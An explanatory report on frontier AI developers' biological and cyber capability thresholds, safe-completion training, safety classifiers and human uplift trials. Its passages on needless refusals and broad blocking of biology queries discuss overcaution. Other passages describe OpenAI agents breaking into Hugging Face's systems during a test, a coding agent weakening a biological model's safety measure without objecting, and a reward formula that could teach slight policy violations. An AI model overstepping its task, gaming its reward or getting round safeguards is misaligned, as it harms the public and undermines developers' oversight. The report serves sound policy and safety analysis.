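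By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to METR. Amazon's threshold requires expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-specialist *reliably* produce and deploy a CBRN weapon, which is harder to meet than a threshold worded in terms of "help". G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, describes a person with only introductory experience of biology. Meta considers small groups with low or moderate skill, and separately considers highly skilled groups with more resources. Microsoft has four levels, from Low to Critical, and a model can count as Low because it does not respond to questions about attacks. This treats refusal as a lack of capability, so a model rated Low may prove more capable than its rating if a user gets around the refusals.

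In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that sets *yellow lines* and *red lines* for models. A model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while developers should suspend work on a model past a red line or keep it from the public. That same month, the laboratory assessed a range of recent models and found none past a red line, but it could not rule out that most of them were past the yellow line in biology and chemistry.

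### Why the novice became the common test

Developers could have based their thresholds on something other than capability, and the Frontier Model Forum compares several options. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. A limit on risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack, would directly address what people care about, but nobody can estimate that probability reliably. A limit on capability is a compromise, since it is a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to measure than risk.

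In May 2025 the six member companies whose thresholds the Forum listed all used some version of the same test: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. One reason for choosing novices is that there are many of them. Convenience probably contributed too, since a company can recruit novices for a trial far more easily than it can recruit weapons specialists. Novices would also be trying to make a known weapon, so experts can check their plans against established facts, which they couldn't do for a weapon that doesn't exist yet.

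The agreement is weaker than it looks because it depends on words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", which the Forum acknowledges developers have to interpret using their own judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices (one in 10,000) or all of them.

The Forum therefore treats reaching the threshold mainly as a reason for a company to investigate further or add safeguards, not as proof that novices can now build weapons. It recommends combining evidence on several tasks, from generating ideas to releasing a weapon, but concedes that nobody knows which combination is enough.

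### When a company cannot rule it out

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. An ambiguous result, which might have left a model with ordinary safeguards under the old policy, now counted as a reason for stronger ones.

The first such case was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached CBRN-3, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. It released Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, rewards for people who report ways around them, and measures against theft of the model.

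OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. METR quotes OpenAI's earlier conclusion that its research assistant, deep research, was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

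Precaution has since become routine. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cyber security. In July Anthropic said it was treating Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. This was not quite a claim that the model had those capabilities. By September, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 did have them.

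Waiting for proof that a model is dangerous could mean waiting until someone uses it in an attack, so it makes sense for a company to act on uncertainty if the safeguards don't burden honest users too much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that, once the necessary protections are in place, the company may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable use of limited staff, because the answer no longer changes much for that model. The drawback is that other developers, and governments deciding how worried to be, learn less about whether the model crossed it.

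### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Fable 5 was open to the public and had classifiers that block work in high-risk areas of biology and cyber security. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. The weapons thresholds apply to the underlying model, so Anthropic had to make one judgement for both products.

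Anthropic said it was difficult to determine with full confidence whether the model had passed the CB-1 threshold. But the model gave specific, usable information that could save even experts substantial time, so the company treated the threshold as passed as a precaution and applied the ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The model was weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious mistakes, so it could not replace most kinds of world-class expert. However, Anthropic thought it could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team developing a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. Anthropic also thought the model might already be able to replace the best experts in a few areas. In one harmless exercise on crop disease,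 for instance, most of the generalist teams using the model outperformed specialist teams that also used it.

Anthropic still added new classifiers to protect against the CB-2 danger by restricting Fable 5's help with advanced biological research. When the classifiers detected such a request in Anthropic's apps, an older, less capable model answered instead. Vetted researchers could apply for fuller access through a separate programme. The restrictions were deliberately broad. Anthropic later wrote that it had launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked" so that people in other fields could use it.

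Anthropic changed the definition of the threshold on 26 May, two weeks before publishing this judgement, saying this would "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold now covers models that can *replace* rare experts. The equivalent level in 2025, CBRN-4, also covered models that substantially *accelerated* a state programme's existing work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as likely to accelerate expert teams, so a verdict of "not crossed" would have been much harder to justify under the older wording.

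A decent argument for the new definition is that almost any good research tool speeds experts up, so a threshold based on acceleration might soon apply to every advanced model and no longer distinguish between them. Even so, a company that can redefine a threshold shortly before a close decision needs outside scrutiny, and Anthropic's policy requires little of it here. The policy guarantees an external review of the company's risk reports only if they are heavily redacted and cover a model that has passed a threshold for automating AI research. Passing CB-2 does not trigger a review, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request one at any time.

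Little would have changed for users if Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 crossed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's plan for models that cross it is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and it did that with Fable 5 anyway. Anthropic would also have had to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers.

The larger difference concerns theft. For models past CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to resist even well-resourced attackers, but it does not commit to doing so alone. It kept its existing security for Mythos 5 and admitted that a determined and sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of using the model's biological abilities without the safeguards. Classifiers do not stop someone who has stolen the model. Anthropic did not think such states were making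 this a priority, and it rated the overall risk of a catastrophe from new weapons as low but higher than for any previous model. In September it reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version.

### A person's ability or the model's own

OpenAI's biology thresholds mostly concern what a person could do with a model, but its cyber thresholds concern what the model can do alone. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cyber security if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when a person has given it only a general goal.

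In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. Astra scored perfectly on one test of developing attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test Astra also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it then found ways to take control through a well-defended browser and operating system. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model.

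OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding in less than four weeks. Anthropic was still only "treating" its models as past the novice threshold 14 months after Opus 4. A cyber attack can be tried on a test computer without harming anyone, and it either works or fails. No company can ask novices to build a biological weapon to see whether they could, so companies have to rely on harmless substitutes and expert opinion.

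The two kinds of threshold also call for safeguards at different times. A model that helps novices becomes dangerous when novices can use it, so most safeguards can wait until release. But a model that can attack computers on its own could do damage during training, even if no user has bad intentions. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber security test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to improve isolation and monitoring.

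A company can still release a model rated Critical. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, but at first it restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts.

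Other developers draw the line between biology and cyber security differently. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold still concerns uplift to human attackers. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, yet Fable 5 came with cyber classifiers. Even OpenAI's High level for cyber security refers to automating attacks or the discovery of flaws, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that AI may greatly strengthen human attackers before it can automate their work. A threshold that measures only the model's independence could miss that period.

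### Should there be warning levels in between?

With Fable 5, Anthropic had to improvise protections for a threshold that it believed the model had not reached. Some critics want companies to plan for such cases by keeping the highest thresholds as firm limits and adding warning levels below them, each based on a single obstacle to making a weapon. A company might promise to add safeguards if its trials showed that people using the model finished a difficult task much faster, or that experts had to correct the model much less often.

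They argue that a company needs evidence that a model can help with every stage of the work to conclude that it has passed CB-2, but needs to find only one weak stage to conclude that it has not. Anthropic's reasoning in June followed this pattern, since it relied on the model's weakness at invention and at recovering from mistakes. Even an honest company can therefore tend towards concluding that a model has not passed the threshold.

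A model's weakness at one stage can be enough to stop a novice, but a well-resourced team may have people who can do that stage themselves. Strong help with the other stages could be what such a team needs, and a warning level would make that help a reason to act.

The case for having only a few clear thresholds is mostly practical. Outsiders can remember two thresholds and notice when a company passes one. Each additional level would need its own tests and would probably be defined by another vague term, and staff might learn to ignore frequent warnings. Specific tests also go out of date. Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance partly because fixed tests could miss new dangers or lead to too much caution, and partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

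OpenAI has already tried an intermediate level, the Medium rating in its first framework, from 2023. The 2024 model o1-preview reached Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. But OpenAI could release a Medium model without reducing the risk further, so the rating changed little, and the 2025 version of the framework kept only High and Critical. OpenAI's experience is evidence against levels with no consequences, but the critics are proposing levels that would have consequences.

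Google DeepMind's tracked level covers attacks that would cause less harm, whereas the critics want earlier signs of the most harmful ones. The company's "alert thresholds" are closer to the proposal, because they should flag a model before it reaches the critical level. But when a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind may move the threshold if it considers the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. The yellow lines in the Shanghai framework are closer still, since passing one leads to stronger safeguards and a controlled release.

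At least one warning level between CB-1 and CB-2 seems worth having, because Anthropic has already acted as if one existed. Setting the exact tests years ahead would probably fail for the reasons Anthropic found in 2024. A company could instead commit to a response in advance and let the tests change, provided it publishes its reasons whenever it sees a warning sign and decides not to act.

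## How detailed may a single answer be?

A company that has put strong safeguards on a model still has to decide what the model may say in a single answer. For years OpenAI trained its models to answer in full when a request's purpose seemed harmless and to refuse when it seemed harmful.

That works for openly malicious requests but works badly for dual-use ones. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of someone who asks how to ignite a firework display. The person may be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives, and the model can't tell which from the question. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave two versions of a similar question to o3, an OpenAI model trained in this way. Both versions were requests for the same technical values,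 but one sounded slightly more suspicious. The model fully answered the neutral version and refused the other outright.

The values would have been equally useful to a bomb-maker whatever the tone of the question, so a limit that depends on tone protects very little. OpenAI introduced an alternative, called safe completion, with GPT-5 in August 2025. This training focuses much more on what the answer contains than on what the user seems to want. When asked the neutral version of the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the values, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a calculation template with the numbers left out. A licensed operator could complete the calculation with some extra work.

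### Training a model to give part of an answer

OpenAI sorts sensitive requests into categories of harm, such as illegal activity, privacy and erotic content, and writes a policy for each that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. In the first stage of training, a reasoning model receives a request with the relevant policy and an instruction to consult it, then writes out its reasoning and its answer. A second model checks the answers against the policy and discards the unsafe ones. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to apply the rules without being shown them.

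The examples teach the model to choose among three kinds of response. It answers directly when the request is harmless. When the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives a safe completion, which is general guidance that nobody could follow as a procedure. When the model cannot safely meet any part of the request, it politely declines, briefly explains why and suggests something else it could do.

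The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, other programs score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Two scoring programs read the request and the final answer. One gives a safety score, *s*, which runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. The other gives a helpfulness score, *h*, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores:

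*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose that a user asks a question to which a full answer would be dangerous. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General answer | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| General answer with a few borderline details | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores for helpfulness and safety, a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. If the company averaged them instead, the full technical answer would get about 0.48, almost as much as the 0.55 for a bare refusal. The bare refusal is safe but gets little reward under the actual formula, so training pushes the model towards the general answer.

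However, the last row of the table shows a weakness. Adding the borderline details raises helpfulness by a third and lowers safety by only a fifth, so the reward goes up. The formula alone does not stop a model from learning to violate a policy slightly when doing so would help the user a lot. Whether the model learns this depends largely on how harshly the safety program scores small violations. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, it would make sense to score even small violations close to zero and accept that the model will sometimes be too cautious.

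### Meaningful facilitation

The safety score can only be as good as the policy it is based on. OpenAI's old policy on illegal activity required the model to refuse any request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, and any request that closely resembled one. Yuan and colleagues think this was appropriate for the first GPT-4 models but makes poor use of newer models' judgement. The new policy is based on *meaningful facilitation*, which means that a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful action. This applies the idea of uplift, used in the capability thresholds, to a single reply instead of a whole model.

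Yuan and colleagues name four of the dimensions on which graders assess facilitation: procedural guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data, and ideation. Their example of a permissible answer is a broad overview of well-known methods of car theft. To extend the example, ordered instructions for stealing a particular model would be procedural guidance, and explaining to a thief why his attempt failed would be troubleshooting. Telling him where the owner parks would disclose sensitive data, and suggesting a method he had not thought of would be ideation.

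Troubleshooting and ideation are important because help of either kind can be useful without being long or detailed. The owner of the humming fuel pump needed only one word. An expert may need only a general suggestion about which approach to try, and a rule based on counting steps and quantities would allow it. But ideation is the hardest dimension to grade, because whether an idea is new to the user depends on what the user already knows, and the grader sees only the request and the answer.

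"Materially" is as vague here as "significantly" is in the capability thresholds, and a grader has even less evidence than a company assessing a whole model, because nobody runs a trial on a single reply. The grader has to estimate from the text alone how much the reply would help somebody, and that estimate can be wrong. For example, a grader would probably mark the expert-quality instruction in Gupta and colleagues' study as unsafe, although it brought no confirmed uplift in most fields. That mistake is reasonable for biological weapons but harder to justify for car locks.

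A user's stated intent can still reduce the detail a model should give. Under OpenAI's policy, if someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that it would give anyone else. Stating a good purpose does not justify more detail, because anyone can claim one, whereas few people falsely announce a plan to kill. American law on weapons instruction makes a similar distinction.

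### Did safe completions work better than refusals?

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and changed only the safety training. In the other, they compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in design, training data and general ability. They had each model answer about 9,000 sensitive requests from real ChatGPT conversations, four times per request. More than half of the requests were about illegal activity. An AI grader labelled the requests as benign, dual-use or malicious and judged the answers.

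Among the released models, the share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher for GPT-5 on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, where only the safety training differed, safe completions improved safety on dual-use requests but made little difference on the others. The evidence is therefore strongest for dual-use requests. Some of GPT-5's gain on malicious requests probably came from its being a better model in general.

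The controlled comparison also found a small regression on malicious requests about illegal activity, where the model trained on safe completions gave slightly more unsafe answers than the one trained to refuse. This is likely because a model that tries to say something useful has more chances to say too much. Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably less severe. Even so, honest users lose least from a plain refusal on these requests, and OpenAI's own policy is to refuse when a user clearly states a plan to cause harm. The finding is a little less worrying because the grader tended to label borderline requests as malicious.

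In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a full point on a four-point scale. But the scale gives the lowest mark to a bare refusal and a higher one to a refusal that adds safety education or harmless alternatives, so a model trained to add these will score better even if the user wanted neither. The scores also cover only the answers that the grader had judged safe.

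The researchers had a model rate each unsafe answer by the severity and likelihood of the possible harm, and they analyzed 620 requests connected with biological risk separately. In that set, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's, including 3.7 percentage points for high harm. These percentages are shares of the unsafe answers, not of all answers. If, hypothetically, one in ten of GPT-5's answers was unsafe, about 1.5% of all its answers would have carried moderate or high harm.

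The biology results also came from two released models that differed in many ways. In the controlled comparison on the same 620 requests, the model trained on safe completions was about as safe as the one trained to refuse, and about half a point more helpful. It is fair to credit the new training with making biology answers more useful without measurably reducing their safety. The evidence that it made unsafe answers less frequent is much weaker.

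OpenAI wrote the policies, trained the models to satisfy them and then graded the results with its own models. A model can learn to score well with one kind of grader without giving answers that other evaluators would consider safer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also shows how much depends on the company's judgement. It reports that the faster version of GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on exploitative sexual content, and that OpenAI's own researchers reviewed the answers and concluded that the violations were not severe.

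As a partial check, OpenAI recruited people with a good record on office and research tasks to compare pairs of answers to 2,000 requests about illegal activity. Three to five people judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer. They did not see OpenAI's policy, so they judged safety by their own standards.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Answers judged more helpful |
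|---|---|---|
| Controlled: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Controlled: refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Released: GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |
| Released: o3 | 85% | 32% |

The remaining comparisons in the helpfulness column were ties. The share of answers that the reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half between o3 and GPT-5. Ordinary reviewers can judge well whether an answer sounds dangerous and whether it is useful, but they are worse at recognising the one detail in a biology answer that would worry a specialist. Their ratings therefore only weakly support the biology results.

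A year later, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, ran a more independent test of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. SecureBio sorted the questions itself into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra refused 82.9% of the questions SecureBio thought a model should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests of the model's training gave much higher scores, with 99.8% safe responses to severe biology requests and 97% to dual-use ones.

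The two sets of figures measure different things. SecureBio counted an answer as a refusal if the system blocked it or if it did not really address the question, while OpenAI counted any answer that stayed within its policy as a pass. A general answer could therefore pass OpenAI's test and fail SecureBio's. SecureBio has also noted that non-refusals vary widely in risk. Still, the gap suggests that an outside specialist would set a stricter limit than OpenAI does, or that the model follows OpenAI's policy less reliably on questions OpenAI did not write.

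The stricter behaviour also led Astra to refuse more harmless questions. SecureBio found that it answered 95.3% of them, down from 99%, so it wrongly turned away nearly five times as many. In OpenAI's own biology test, needless refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. In biology, then, Astra became safer partly by refusing more often, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as both safer and less prone to needless refusals across all subjects.

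### What the rules cover, by field and stage

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company intends its models to behave. The October 2025 version forbids "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illegal, could harm people or property, or could cause harm on a large scale (OpenAI, 2025). On subjects with both good and bad uses, the model should give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions, calculations or strategic insights that could increase the risk. These limits apply even when a user asks for historical or educational reasons. Later revisions probably changed little of this, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the August 2026 update as mostly about teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance.

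The rule is one of a few that neither users nor companies building on the model can override, but it is partly an aspiration. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Model Spec for behaviour it expects within about three months, and that its released models do not yet follow it fully. The Model Spec also covers only the model. Separate usage policies set out what customers may do with OpenAI's products, and monitoring and enforcement can stop a conversation that the model would have continued. The company keeps some of the finer distinctions private, and its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that it withholds details that could help people get around its safeguards.

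For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the Model Spec rules out any steps towards "creating, obtaining, magnifying, or deploying" them, which covers acquisition, production and release. The list omits planning, though the ban on strategic insights presumably covers it. Because the rule forbids usable steps at every stage, the stages differ in practice in how much legitimate work is closely related to the forbidden work. A question about acquisition, for example, may have a harmless legal answer, and the Model Spec has the model confirm that a certain virus is on the US government's list of regulated agents.

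Limits on help with production are harder to set because much of the work looks like ordinary laboratory work. For users without special approval, OpenAI adds restrictions beyond what it has trained the model to refuse. These cover help that would make some dual-use laboratory work easier, such as troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses, improving methods of working with toxins, or scaling up restricted processes. All of these tasks come late in a project, when someone already knows the theory and is trying to get it to work.

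The Model Spec makes an exception to the answer limit for text that users supply themselves. The model may translate, summarise or tidy up restricted material in that text, because the user already has it and other tools could do the same. The model may not add anything, fill in missing parts or correct instructions meant for harm. The reasoning is about uplift, with the user's own document as the baseline. It works well for spelling corrections but less well for translation, which can let people read a document they could not read before. OpenAI would answer that they could already translate it with free software.

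In cyber security, the limits allow some of a defender's normal tasks and block others. The public version of OpenAI's Astra can review code for weaknesses and write patches, but it refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program showing that an attacker could use a flaw (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)). In OpenAI's tests, the public version completed 2.4% of requests for such programs, compared with 92% for the version available to vetted defenders. For users without approval, OpenAI also restricts large-scale searches for flaws and linking several exploits together.

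It makes sense to stop at that point because a patch makes a system safer no matter who has it, while a working exploit is already most of an attack. But anyone who learns where a flaw is and how to fix it has also learned where to attack systems that nobody has patched yet. Astra had the patches to work from in the test of known flaws on which it scored perfectly. An attacker could take the public version's diagnosis and finish the work with his own skill or another tool, so the limit holds back novices more than professionals.

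| Field | What OpenAI's public models may give | What they should withhold | Covered by the extra monitor described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Neutral facts and general explanation | Steps towards a weapon; some troubleshooting and scaling-up of laboratory work | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological | Neutral facts and general explanation | Steps towards a weapon | Not listed |
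| Explosives | Safety standards and general principles | Building instructions and design values | Not listed |
| Cyber security | Code review and patches | Proof-of-concept exploits; large-scale searches for flaws | Yes |

OpenAI runs the extra monitor only in fields that its capability thresholds cover, so radiological questions have one fewer layer of protection than biological ones.

Anthropic has relied more on blocking whole subjects, as it did with biology when it launched Fable 5. It sends questions on a blocked subject to a less capable model, whereas OpenAI's safe completions limit how much detail an answer gives. Diverting questions is easier to enforce because the classifier only has to recognise the subject. But a student with a harmless question loses the best model's help, while OpenAI's approach would give that student a good general explanation.

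Anthropic also continues to offer one model with two sets of limits. Its *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the standing instructions for the model in its chat apps, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model. Google DeepMind's framework applies to whole models and does not by itself set how detailed an answer may be.

### Classifiers that check each exchange

Training does not make a model follow its policy every time, so OpenAI also runs separate programs that check conversations about biology, chemistry and cyber security as they happen. A fast classifier first flags messages about these subjects. A slower reasoning model then classifies the response by which part of OpenAI's list of threats it falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. This saves money because the more expensive reasoning model runs on only a small part of the traffic.

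For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity patterns while it writes. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until another check is complete. If that check finds the content isn't harmful, the answer continues. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because the internal patterns differ.

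OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. Suppose the model lets through 3% of unsafe requests and the classifiers, tested alone, miss 10%. If the failures are unrelated, 0.3% of unsafe requests get past both. If the same requests fool both, the figure could be as high as 3%, in which case the classifiers would add no protection. High scores for each layer alone therefore don't establish how safe the whole system is.

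The limit can also vary with the account. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary that the company can switch on for users it considers risky. With it on, the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber help it normally gives. Safe completions began as a way to avoid guessing at intent, but OpenAI now uses signs of intent to choose which limit applies. That is sensible, because OpenAI can learn more about a person from a whole account than from one question. It also means that no single published rule describes what a given user will receive. However, checks on one exchange cannot detect someone who collects the parts of a forbidden answer in separate conversations.

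### When the system does the work itself

AI *agents* can do a task on a computer for a user without teaching the user how to do it. They write and run programs, use websites and work for hours with little supervision. A limit on detailed instructions does not cover this kind of help. The scoring programs for safe completions read only the user's request and the model's final answer, and after a long harmful task an agent's final answer could be a single sentence reporting that it had finished.

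*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how Lukosiute had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, modify a publicly available biological AI model in a way that weakened one of its safety measures. Lukosiute is an AI engineer with no background in biology, and the work took a weekend. The agent never refused or asked about the purpose of the task. She never needed step-by-step instructions because the agent carried out the steps.

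This demonstration does not measure uplift. It had no comparison group, and Lukosiute had professional skill in AI and could use published code, which an earlier expert team had lacked. She also had to intervene several times. The modified model improved clearly on the material used to train it, but its improvement on new material was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers consider the immediate danger low because better public models already exist. Still, it is striking that a task with obvious safety implications led to no refusals.

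One explanation is that the task was almost entirely ordinary software engineering. A classifier that looks for dangerous biology in text may find little in a program that downloads files and starts a training run. Thousands of scientists ask for nearly identical work every day. Righetti and colleagues want developers to test whether their agents can modify or build hazardous biological models, and to extend classifiers to such work, but they accept that telling harmful from legitimate coding will need more research.

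OpenAI has started to grade what its agents do as well as what they write. For Astra, it ran tests based on difficult real conversations and scored the safety of the actions the model took through connected services. It also trained the model in simulated computing environments, many of them modelled on real use, to avoid actions that would meaningfully increase cyber security risk. OpenAI reports that Astra behaves more safely than its predecessor when users ask an agent to help with fraud or with planning a violent attack. These are again the company's own tests, and in both examples the user's purpose is fairly plain from the request.

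The meaningful facilitation standard applies to agents better than a ban on detailed steps does. If the test is how far a response lowers the barrier to harm, then doing the work for someone lowers it at least as much as explaining how. Enforcement is harder with agents, because a system can hold back a paragraph until a classifier has checked it, but an action may take effect at once. OpenAI runs another monitor to catch agents that go beyond their users' requests, but acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor stops them. The company also warned that its extra checks on Astra would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks not directly related to cyber security.

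Agents' ability to do the work themselves matters most in cyber security, where no stage needs a laboratory. In biology an agent can do only the computing, unless someone connects it to automated equipment, which researchers are beginning to do. Reviewers can learn less from the output of that computing than from a written answer, because a program for a vaccine project and a program for a weapon may look much the same. Companies will therefore have to rely more on judging who the user is and what the work is for, which safe completions had let them avoid.

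## How much do AI systems help people in controlled trials?

Capability thresholds and answer limits both depend on uplift, which is how much an AI system improves people's performance. Researchers have tried to measure it in about a dozen studies, most of them in biology. Some detected no gain, while one reported that people became about four times as accurate. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks, which ranged from answering exam questions to growing cells in a laboratory.

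### How to set up an uplift trial

To test whether a chatbot helps beginners repair cars, a researcher can randomly assign who gets access to it, so that the two groups are similar on average in everything else. If the beginners chose instead, the keenest might pick the chatbot, and they might have repaired more cars even without it.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as success. A working engine is clear evidence, but a repair may take days. Beginners can write a repair plan in an afternoon, but a mechanic then has to judge whether it would work, and may rate a plan too highly because it is well written. The mechanic should at least not know which beginners had help, a precaution known as *blinding*. The beginners themselves can't be blinded, because they know whether they used a chatbot.

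To test how much AI helps with weapons-related tasks, researchers use exam questions, written plans that nobody carries out, or harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. They also have to keep the comparison group from using AI, which is harder now that search engines show AI summaries above their results.

Whether to leave the model's safeguards on depends on the purpose of the trial. A trial with the safeguards on measures how much the model helps an ordinary user, while a trial with them off measures how much it could help someone who got past them. The second measurement is closer to what the capability thresholds are about.

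### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. None had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques, though most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects.

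All participants had the same equipment and safety training. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other group could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The staff who measured the results did not know which group each sample came from.

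The trial's main outcome, registered before the work began, was completion of all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without.

*difference* = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points

*ratio* = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79

The AI group succeeded slightly less often, but one more success in that group would have made the two rates almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI preventing three quarters of the successes or more than doubling them.

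AI looks more useful in the separate tasks, especially growing cells.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.5 points | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, people who attended almost every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 17.2 points | 1.28 |

Success rates were higher with AI in four of the five tasks. Only the last result in the table is statistically significant, and it deserves some caution because it leaves out everyone who dropped out and is one of several comparisons the researchers made. People with AI also reached the cell-growing goal about six days sooner.

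Hong and colleagues then divided the work into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, but not to have helped more of them finish within eight weeks. With more time, the additional people who got further might have finished, or they might have got stuck at the same late steps as the others.

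### Where the figure of 1.4 comes from

Nine successes are too few to support strong conclusions, so after seeing the results, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. In this model, each task's results inform the estimates for the others, and participants can differ in ability. The researchers estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is about an 85% chance that AI helps at all with such a task.

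This interval and the earlier one both end at 2.62 by coincidence. The earlier one is for completing the core sequence, and this one is for a single typical task. For the core sequence, the pooled model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

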